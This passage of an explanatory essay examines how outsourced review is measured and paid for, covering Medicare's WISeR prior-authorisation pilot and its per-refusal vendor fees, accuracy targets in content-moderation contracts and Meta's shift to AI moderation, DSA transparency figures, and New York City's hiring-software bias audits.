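The first is probably closer to the truth in most insurance schemes, since people tend to make the effort to appeal when they expect to win. But some of the strongest cases will be among the 990, because a patient with dementia and no family nearby is unlikely to appeal. Even if the ten appeals were a random sample, the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

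A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake with the information it had. The doctor may have sent a missing scan with the appeal, or the insurer may have given in because fighting would cost more than the care. "Error rate" suggests a share of all the software's decisions, but the figure covers only refusals. If the insurer in the example had approved another 9,000 requests correctly, even 900 wrong refusals would be 9% of its decisions, though the harm to those 900 patients would be no smaller.

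Independent clinicians could estimate how many of the 990 refusals were wrong by reviewing the full medical records for 100 of them, drawn at random, without being told what the insurer decided. If they judged 30 of the 100 refusals to be wrong, the true share among the 990 would probably lie between 21% and 40%, or roughly 210 to 400 people. Mixing in some approved requests would keep the clinicians from guessing the insurer's decision, and would also show how often the insurer pays for care it shouldn't.

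For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019, and concluded that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules. A 2018 report by the same office found that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The reports cover different periods and neither was about nH Predict, but the gap between 13% and 75% is a good indication of how far a reversal rate can mislead about the share of all refusals that were wrong.

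Thirteen per cent is still a lot of wrongly refused patients. The random sample matters for another reason, which is that an insurer can't improve its result by making appeals more tiresome. It can easily reduce the *number* of reversals that way. (Social media platforms that count successful appeals against removed posts have the same difficulty.)

### Why review care at all

Doctors have a financial interest too. Original Medicare, the government-run programme, pays them for each service, so they earn as much from an unnecessary injection as from a necessary one. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, points out that unneeded treatment can harm patients by causing infections and anxiety and by leaving them to pay part of the bill.

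There is good evidence that some common procedures are of little use. In a 2002 trial, Moseley and colleagues gave some patients with arthritic knees a real arthroscopy, in which surgeons clean out the joint through small cuts, and gave others only the cuts. The real operation relieved pain no better than the fake one. Fraud and overcharging are also a problem. Medicare's yearly spending on skin substitutes, which cover chronic wounds, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, according to government figures. Changes in patients' wounds are very unlikely to explain that increase. Taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums share the cost.

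In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026), a physician who writes for employers about health cover, argues that reviewing elective procedures with no clear evidence of benefit can save money and spare patients side effects. He also warns that these reviews cause friction for patients and doctors.

Insurers usually decide what care to cover through *prior authorisation*, in which the doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay before treating the patient. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million such decisions in 2023, while Original Medicare made fewer than 400,000. CMS set out to narrow that gap.

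### How WISeR pays its reviewers

On 1 January 2026 CMS began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year experiment covering Original Medicare patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Each state has one technology company that reviews requests, and CMS encourages the companies to use AI. The six are Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

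The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, and skin substitutes in some regions. Some sources count 13 services and others 41, presumably because they divide the same list differently. CMS excluded emergency care, services available only to hospital inpatients, and anything that would be dangerous to delay.

A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, and the company should answer within three days, or two if the patient's health is at risk. An approval lasts 120 days. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, Medicare suspends the bill while the company checks the medical records.

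CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what the company earns when it refuses a request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The *regional benchmark* is Medicare's average spending on that service and anything else billed with it on the same day, not counting the patient's share. It serves as an estimate of the money the refusal saved. The *discount* is the share of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is meant to keep the company from being paid for savings that would have happened anyway. The *quality multiplier* depends on a score that includes accuracy and speed.

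For a service with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10%, the sums work out as follows.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal | Payment per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $225.00 | $0 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $213.75 | $0 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 | $0 |

CMS, which pays clinics for patients' results in its ACCESS experiment, here pays companies for saying no.

The quality multiplier is too weak to change that incentive much. A company that gets 1,000 requests and correctly refuses 200 of them earns $45,000 with a top quality score. If it wrongly refuses another 50 and doctors get ten of those overturned, 240 refusals stand and it earns $48,600, even with the lowest quality score. In general, a company that falls from the top band to the bottom one needs only about 11% more refusals that stand to make up the loss.

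#### The other safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists stronger protections than the multiplier. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors may resubmit as often as they like and can ask to speak to a clinician. The company must handle those resubmissions at its own expense and can earn only one payment for each patient and service, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a company that performs badly.

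Expulsion is a serious threat to a company that hopes to expand with the programme, but the rules on reversals protect patients less well than they seem to. A patient can't formally appeal against a refused request, only against a rejected bill. The doctor therefore has to provide the treatment and bill Medicare first, and few clinics will implant an expensive nerve stimulator on those terms. If the patient gives up after a refusal, there is no reversal and the company keeps its fee. It also keeps the fee if the doctor waits more than 120 days before trying again, because CMS then treats the request as new.

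Companies may also refuse a request because the paperwork is incomplete. Under the guide's criteria, they seem to earn the usual fee for such a refusal if the request contained a few basic details and nobody resubmits it. A company could therefore earn as much by refusing a busy clinic that missed one document as by refusing a fraudulent one.

WISeR exempts a doctor or clinic from review if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and 90% or more are approved. This spares careful doctors paperwork and saves the company the cost of reviewing their requests. It also means that if a doctor makes ten requests, the company can keep that doctor under review by refusing two instead of one.

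"Averted spending" can overstate what Medicare saves, because a patient who is refused one treatment often gets another. If Medicare refuses a $1,000 procedure and then pays $850 for physiotherapy and painkillers, it saves $150. But the formula doesn't subtract the cost of the second treatment, so the reviewing company reports a larger saving and Medicare owes it up to $225, for a net loss of up to $75.

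### The first months

CMS expected software to speed up decisions. Its *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites Medicare Advantage plans that reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria. The plans' reports of their own speed aren't evidence that their decisions were accurate.

WISeR began badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records, received about 1,000 pages, and published them in autumn 2026. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer had warned before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would have to approve everything for a while. Doctors in Ohio still complained of weeks-long waits, and some described patients crying in pain.

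Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter had sent no letters. CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns". Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical reviews. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later demanded a corrective action plan from Virtix because it was too slow.

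Delays like these are partly the result of a rushed project, and a company earns nothing by being slow. Refusals are more worrying. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. EFF sees this as support for reports of unusually high refusal rates. But CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so even an honest reviewer might refuse many requests, especially while doctors were still learning what to send. As with the 1,000 refusals above, it's unclear from the count whether a reviewer was strict or greedy.

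#### Fewer injections

The best evidence so far is a study by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, published in JAMA in October 2026. They used a large database of electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the results.

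Steroid injections for back pain, the most common service in WISeR, fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did are a good control, and they showed no significant change, so prior authorisation probably caused the fall. In Levin-Scherz's raw figures, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere, so most of the gap is growth that the pilot states didn't share.

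The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Barnett suggests that doctors are adapting, and asks whether the extra work is worthwhile if it ends up changing little about who gets care (Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026)). The early drop may also include patients who were stuck in a queue.

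Neprash says it isn't yet clear from the study whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Medicare's accounts and the companies' pay would look the same either way. The companies earn nothing when a doctor decides not to bother asking, so the payment formula doesn't count a fall in requests, which could be WISeR's largest saving or its largest harm.

Researchers could use medical records to help answer Neprash's question, by checking whether the patients who missed out met Medicare's criteria and whether they later needed surgery or stronger painkillers. CMS could also have independent clinicians re-review a random sample of refusals and publish the result for each company. Its audits may already do part of this. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked when CMS would share the first audit's findings. In their letter, published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), they also asked how many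 refusals doctors had appealed, how many were overturned and what share of refused requests Medicare eventually paid for. The appeal figures would help, but much less than the audit's findings.

### Attempts to stop it

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that CMS's notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO reasoned in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* that the notice substantially affects the rights and obligations of patients and those who treat them. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that the finding allowed opponents to use a fast procedure for repealing rules. Democrats tried this in July, but the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up their resolution.

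Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June the Republican-led House appropriations committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in Original Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try again in the next spending bill, before Democrats take control of both houses in January.

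## Content moderation contracts: accuracy targets and users' exposure to harm

Social media platforms pay outside companies to decide whether thousands of posts should stay up. A wrong decision can leave a threat online or delete a harmless photograph. The platform is the purchaser, the outside company is the vendor, and the users who see the threat or lose the photograph are the beneficiaries. Platforms judge these companies largely by "accuracy", which measures how often a moderator's decision matches the platform's own.

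### From platform to contractor to moderator

Platforms outsource the vast majority of content moderation, often to companies that also run call centres, according to NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*. Facebook has used Cognizant and Accenture in the United States. In Africa it used Sama in Kenya and then Teleperformance in Ghana, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025).

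Platforms outsource moderation in large part because it costs less. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) reports that a Cognizant moderator in Arizona earns $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee gets $240,000 in pay, bonuses and shares. *Emerging Market Trend* (2023), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that contractors have more experience and can expand as the platform grows, but that the platform may need to keep auditing them.

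The contract usually includes a service level agreement (SLA), which sets targets and the penalties for missing them. These agreements are rarely public, but contractors sometimes advertise their results. Conectys' *Content Moderation Outsourcing* (2025) gives figures for an unnamed "global social media giant".

| Measure | What it appears to count | Client's target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Posts handled, compared with the expected volume | 100% | 113.3% |
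| Latency | Posts reviewed within the agreed time | 80% | 97.02% |
| Accuracy | Decisions that a second reviewer would confirm | 91.97% | 94.69% |

Conectys says that many contractors aim to review urgent text within an hour and short videos within one or two hours. Platforms pay per post, per hour, per full-time worker or by a mix of these. A contractor that misses a target may owe a penalty or a credit against later bills, or have to produce an improvement plan. Conectys advises purchasers to ask about these terms before they sign, but doesn't publish its own.

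Contractors that are paid by the post or given a volume target have a reason to hurry. The accuracy target is meant to counteract this, but as in the multitask model, it works only if it measures the care that users need.

### How platforms score accuracy

Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant's site in Phoenix. One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of those decisions at random. A second Cognizant employee reviewed the sample, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the second reviewer's answers. Miguel's accuracy score was the share of sampled decisions upheld after these checks.

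For each post, Miguel had to judge correctly whether it broke the rules and which rule it broke. If he correctly removed a post but gave the wrong reason, that counted as an error, the same as leaving up a death threat. A user needs to know the reason to appeal sensibly, but other users are equally safe whichever reason Miguel picks.

Miguel had a low opinion of the score. He pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct. Agreement shows that two reviewers apply the rules in the same way, as the clinicians and the AI judge did in VERA-MH, but the rules themselves may be poor. Facebook's policy at the time did not treat autism as a protected characteristic, so it allowed a post stating that autistic people should be sterilised, and a moderator who removed the post would have lost a point.

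The sample is also too small to judge one person. With 55 audited posts a week, a moderator whose true accuracy was exactly 95%, Facebook's target, would score below the target by chance in about half of all weeks. A moderator whose true accuracy was 92% would still pass in about one week in six. At a site with 1,000 moderators, however, the same audits cover about 55,000 decisions a week, which is plenty for judging the contractor.

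Cognizant never held the 95% target for long. Its score in Phoenix was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92% in February 2019. Its site in Tampa, Florida, had a target of 98%, which Outsource Accelerator describes as contractual, and averaged around 92%, according to documents that Business Insider cites. CRN reported that Cognizant was getting $200 million from Facebook to moderate violent content.

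### What the targets did to moderators

The penalties for moderators are much better documented than those for contractors. In Phoenix, a moderator whose score fell below 95 risked dismissal. For TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025), reporters spoke to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. Pay depended partly on targets for virtually all moderators, and bonuses could make up a quarter of their total salary. Several had lost their jobs for missing targets, including one in Honduras who was in a severe mental health crisis at the time.

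People whose income depends on a score will work to raise it. In Phoenix, moderators appealed their marks, which they called "getting the point back". Some waited for auditors in the car park, and one auditor began carrying a gun to work after moderators threatened him. NYU Stern also found that disputes with quality reviewers took up time and attention.

The system also discouraged moderators from asking about unclear posts, where users most need somebody to stop and think. Miguel could ask a more senior colleague for help, but this took time, and managers wanted an explanation if his daily count fell into the 200s. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant's managers didn't like to send difficult cases to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. When the rules did not cover images of erotic choking, a team leader made up a rule that they could stay up unless the fingers pressed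 into the skin.

Much of the harm to moderators comes from the material itself. Many have described symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim over moderators' trauma. The Intercept (2020) reported that Accenture added 48 minutes to the shifts of many North American moderators soon afterwards. Volume targets make the harm worse because they determine how much a person must watch and how soon the next video starts. In Phoenix, moderators had nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from what they had seen.

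TBIJ heard from many moderators who thought their targets were attainable and from others who thought they were unsustainable. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the accounts didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five moderators who volunteered to speak at the Phoenix site agreed, but their boss sat beside them during the conversation.

### Two ways to reach the target

Suppose 2,000 of a platform's 100,000 posts are harmful. A moderator who approves every post without looking scores 98% for accuracy, which is enough to meet the target in Tampa, but users see all 2,000 harmful posts.

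A real moderator who approved everything would be caught. Posts enter the review queue only after users report them or software flags them, so the queue contains a higher share of harmful posts than the platform does. If 20% of the queue breaks the rules, approving everything scores 80%, and the contractor will soon notice. The share of posts that break the rules varies a good deal. One of the Phoenix employees said that most of what moderators saw was mild, since people report photographs they just dislike.

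Even with a realistic queue, contractors can make very dangerous mistakes. Suppose two contractors each review 100,000 posts, of which 80,000 are harmless, 15,000 are spam and 5,000 are threats of violence.

| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 0 | 0 |
| Spam missed | 5,000 | 0 |
| Threats missed | 0 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Error if a threat counts 50 times as much as spam | 5,000 | 250,000 |

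Contractor A leaves users with some irritating advertisements. Contractor B misses every threat but gets the same accuracy score, and the same pay if its bonus depends on that score. The last row shows the *severity-weighted error*, which multiplies each mistake by an agreed measure of its harm and adds up the results.

The extreme case of contractor B is unlikely, but a milder version is easy to imagine. Spam is repetitive and quick to recognise, while recognising a threat may require knowledge of slang or of an earlier quarrel. A contractor that is short of time can therefore improve its score faster by practising on spam. Random audits won't reveal much about this either, because a sample of 55 posts from this queue contains only two or three threats. The platform would have to audit a fixed number of threats separately.

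### Why platforms set one target

Platforms have decent reasons for holding every moderator to the same standard. In 2018 Facebook had moderators at more than 20 sites reviewing posts in over 50 languages. A user in Manila should get the same decision as one in Lisbon. Critics had attacked the company both for failing to stop hate speech during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar and for removing an excerpt from the American Declaration of Independence. Newton reports that Facebook's focus on accuracy grew out of years of such criticism.

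Asking moderators to do whatever seems right can also fail to protect users, because moderators' own judgement can be alarmingly poor. One Phoenix moderator apparently denied the Holocaust, an auditor tried to persuade colleagues that the earth is flat, and several employees came to believe the conspiracy videos they were supposed to review.

A single figure is also easier to put in a contract. With severity weights, the platform and the contractor would have to agree on how many pieces of spam equal one threat and on which posts are threats. Contractors might well dispute how posts were classified whenever money depended on it.

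These arguments support a common rulebook and regular audits, but they don't support counting all errors equally. A platform could require moderators everywhere to make the same decision about the same content, yet still set a higher accuracy target for threats than for spam. It could audit each category separately.

### Measures closer to what users see

*Prevalence* is the share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Platforms estimate it by having reviewers label the content in a random sample of views. Unlike contract accuracy, it includes posts that never reached the queue, and it gives more weight to posts with more views.

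In the second quarter of 2026, 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook were of violent or graphic content that broke the rules, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta had reported 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier and attributed the rise to world events. The figure for rule-breaking nudity fell from between 0.10% and 0.11% to between 0.07% and 0.08%.

Users' exposure to harm can vary widely even at such a low prevalence. Suppose everyone views 1,000 posts a week and prevalence is 0.1%. If the harmful views are spread at random, each user sees one on average, and about 63% of users see at least one. If they all go to the same 1% of users, each of them sees 100 and everyone else sees none. The second pattern could be much worse, especially if a recommendation system is sending material about self-harm to people who are already unwell.

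Prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that prevalence rose that year for nudity, violence and bullying, largely because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers. Prevalence also measures violations of the platform's own rules, so a platform can lower it by loosening those rules.

Meta then announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The next report showed the fall in nudity, which Meta credits to AI models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta may be right, but a change of method between the two reports makes it hard to know how much of the fall users would have noticed, particularly if similar models remove the posts and label the sample.

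Removal counts are a worse measure of users' exposure to harm than prevalence. Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. In January, Meta had cut back its automated scanning, saying it made too many mistakes. The lower count could mean fewer mistaken removals, more hate left online, or both.

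Meta now publishes *precision*, the share of its removals that were correct. At the end of June 2026 this averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Precision matters to people whose posts are removed, but a platform can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations, and it doesn't count violations the platform missed.

Appeals data have a similar gap. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that European users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. As with insurers' refusals, that rate covers only challenged decisions. It mostly concerns restrictions on people's own posts and accounts, so it is weak evidence about threats that stayed up. The reversals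 still considerably benefited the people who got their posts and accounts back.

Another way to measure harm is to survey users. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told a US Senate committee in November 2023 that in a 2021 internal survey, about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days. Much of this happens in private messages, which a sample of views in the main feed would miss, and a single message may not break any rule. Survey results can be skewed because people forget, and those with bad experiences may be more likely to respond. But unlike the other measures, surveys can detect harm that the platform's rules don't mention.

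### Advertisers, the other purchaser

Advertisers provide most of the platforms' income, and they want their own measure, the *brand-safety* rate. This is the share of adverts that did not appear near content an advertiser would find embarrassing.

Suppose a feed gets a million post views, including 2,000 of harmful posts, and shows 200,000 adverts. If the platform places adverts at random, about 400 appear next to something harmful, and the brand-safety rate is 99.8%. The platform could then stop placing adverts beside posts that look risky and reduce the 400 to 40. The rate would rise to 99.98%, but users would still view harmful posts 2,000 times.

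Advertisers' demands can help users indirectly, because people who make money from outrageous posts will produce fewer if the money stops. According to the website of the EU's code on disinformation, disinfocode.eu (2026), signatories that place adverts commit to cutting off such income and to improving data on how well their controls work. But TikTok did not sign up to a measure that gives independent auditors access to check such reporting, according to a TikTok report on the site.

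### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. Those with more than 45 million EU users must do so twice a year. The reports must include what the European Commission calls "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation. They don't have to include human moderators' accuracy, so the scores in contractors' service-level agreements can stay private.

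Early reports were hard to compare because every platform used its own format. A common template now applies. The first reports to use it, covering the second half of 2025, were due in late February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) promised clearer information and easier comparisons between platforms.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested this on the eight largest social media platforms. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own, and the last is calculated from them. *Recall* is the share of real violations that the system catches. The violations it misses are false negatives.

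| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the tested content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
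| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Facebook reports 100% accuracy although its systems miss almost half of all violations. Both can be true if violations are rare, just as a moderator who approves everything can have high accuracy. Per 100 violations, a system with Facebook's figures misses 48 and wrongly removes about two harmless posts, or about 50 errors in total. If those 100 violations are among 10,000 or more posts, the error rate is at most about 0.5%, and accuracy rounds to 100%.

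The same reasoning gives the last column for the other platforms. For TikTok to have such high precision and recall but only 91.8% accuracy, about 96% of the content it tested must have been violations. TikTok therefore seems to have measured accuracy on a sample made up mostly of violations, while Facebook measured it on something much closer to everything people post. An accuracy of 92% on TikTok's sample may well be a better result than 100% on Facebook's.

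Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same sample. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy must be at least about 89%, whatever the mix of posts, but Snapchat reported a lower figure. Snapchat reported by country, so it may have averaged the three figures in incompatible ways.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to take literally. In those six months, it reported taking nearly 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative. If automated systems took most of those actions, and caught only 0.15% of all violations, users in Europe would have posted well over ten billion pieces of forbidden content. YouTube more likely calculated the figure in an unusual way. It reported adverts separately, with a recall of 99.96%.

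Trujillo and colleagues also found that only Facebook and Instagram reported error rates for all 24 of the EU's official languages. The law requires this breakdown because a system that works in English may fail in Maltese. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country.

The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so researchers can compare the records with the reports. For decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules, Facebook's totals were close, with 184 million in the database and 172 million in the report. Snapchat reported 19.8 million but sent records of 0.7 million. X reported 20.9 million and sent no records. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no records as fully automated.

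The template is still an improvement because it makes these comparisons easier. It would be more useful if platforms also had to state what content they tested, how common violations were in it, and who decided the right answer.

### AI in place of contractors

Platforms are now replacing many of these contractors with their own AI. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would reduce its reliance on outside vendors over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Accenture is one of the vendors Meta has paid, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI handled half of Meta's content review by June and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. Social Media Today found that Meta's moderation staff for the EU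 fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between two reports in 2026.

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). Some of the moderators TikTok dismissed are contesting the cuts (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

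Meta lists repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks it wants to hand over to software, which can't be traumatised. This would remove one of the worst harms of the old system, though moderators would also lose their wages. AI can also work in many more languages. Meta's systems previously covered around 80, and the new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online.

Meta's evidence that the new systems are better is encouraging but selective. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also cut views of adverts containing scams and other serious violations by 7%, and helped reduce user reports of impersonation by more than 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. The last two results are closer to users' experience than anything in a typical SLA. Meta also promised to deploy each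 system only after it had consistently outperformed current methods, a sensible rule for a purchaser.

But Meta chose which tests to describe and gave no sample sizes. It also decides what counts as a mistake. When Cognizant reviewed the posts, Facebook at least had a commercial reason to grade its vendor strictly. With its own AI, Meta is both vendor and purchaser, and it has told the public that the change will work.

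TikTok's evidence is mostly about precision. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as reporting that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. If its precision stayed the same, more than two million of the automated removals were wrong. The 97.6% figure would not change if TikTok's systems began to miss more threats.

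By November 2026 Meta said that, on average, its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), however, summarises problems that Meta employees described to the Guardian. They spoke of "skeleton teams", systems that misunderstand nuance, particularly outside English, and users who find it harder than before to get a wrong decision corrected. These employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs and may be inclined to notice failures. They may also be right, because an average can improve while the errors that matter most get worse.

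Suppose human moderators reviewing a batch of posts make 90 mistakes about spam and miss 10 threats, while an AI system reviewing the same batch makes 67 mistakes about spam and misses 20 threats. The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall (87 instead of 100) but misses twice as many threats. Meta could show that this isn't happening by publishing recall for its most serious categories in each language, based on a random sample of views that outside reviewers label without knowing what the AI decided.

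## Bias audits bought by employers, and an experiment in who pays the auditor

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an outside auditor check some of their hiring software for bias. The employer, or the vendor that sells the software, chooses and pays the auditor. The audit is meant to protect job applicants. If it is poor, a qualified applicant may lose a job because of the software and never learn that the employer used it.

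### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The law covers any tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or AI to score, rank or recommend candidates, if its output "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision about hiring or promotion, in the words of an IT company's guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. This can include a program that ranks CVs, but not one that only stores them.

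An employer may use such a tool only if the tool was audited within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't own a stake in the employer or the vendor, but may take a fee from either. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

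The law does not require the employer to act on a bad result. It relies on publicity and on other laws that already forbid discrimination in hiring.

A vendor can commission one audit and give it to all its customers. This saves small employers money, and pooling their records gives the auditor more applicants to count. But pooling can hide bias at individual employers. Suppose two employers each get applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. At the first, the tool passes 500 men and 250 women, and at the second it passes 250 men and 500 women. The pooled figures show 750 men and 750 women passing, so the tool looks fair, although at each company it passes one sex at twice the rate of the other.

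### The impact ratio

The city requires auditors to report an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, and 50% is the highest rate of any group, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city doesn't set a minimum ratio.

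Some tools score people instead of passing or rejecting them. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the best few. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, and that includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.33.

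#### Job performance

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.

A tool can also score 1 while treating one group much worse. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each would do the job well. The tool selects exactly the 40 capable men. It can't predict which women would do well, perhaps because the company has employed few of them, so it selects 40 women at random, of whom about 16 are capable. The tool scores 1 because both groups have a selection rate of 40%, but it has rejected about 24 capable women and no capable men.

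A low ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is unfair. If a job requires a licence that fewer people in one group hold, any sensible screening will produce a low ratio. Federal law lets an employer defend such a test by showing that the job requires it, but the city's audit doesn't cover whether it does.

#### Age, disability and small groups

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. It doesn't cover age or disability. A video-interview tool that marks down people who stammer, or a CV screen that penalises a two-year gap for cancer treatment, could still have excellent ratios.

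Disability is hard to include in the audit because many applicants prefer not to disclose a disability, and disabilities differ so much that an average across all of them would mean little. Having people with particular disabilities try the tool might be a better check. Age is much easier to count, so it is harder to see why the audit omits it too. Applicants get instructions for requesting an accommodation or a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to offer a different process.

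Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is partly justified, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. If a tool passes half of a large group, and each of the 20 people in a small group also has a 50% chance of passing, the small group's ratio will fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time by chance. But the tool may still discriminate against a group that is too small to measure reliably.

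Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list demographic coverage, data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the problems they met. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells such software, so they were criticising a measure that brings them business.

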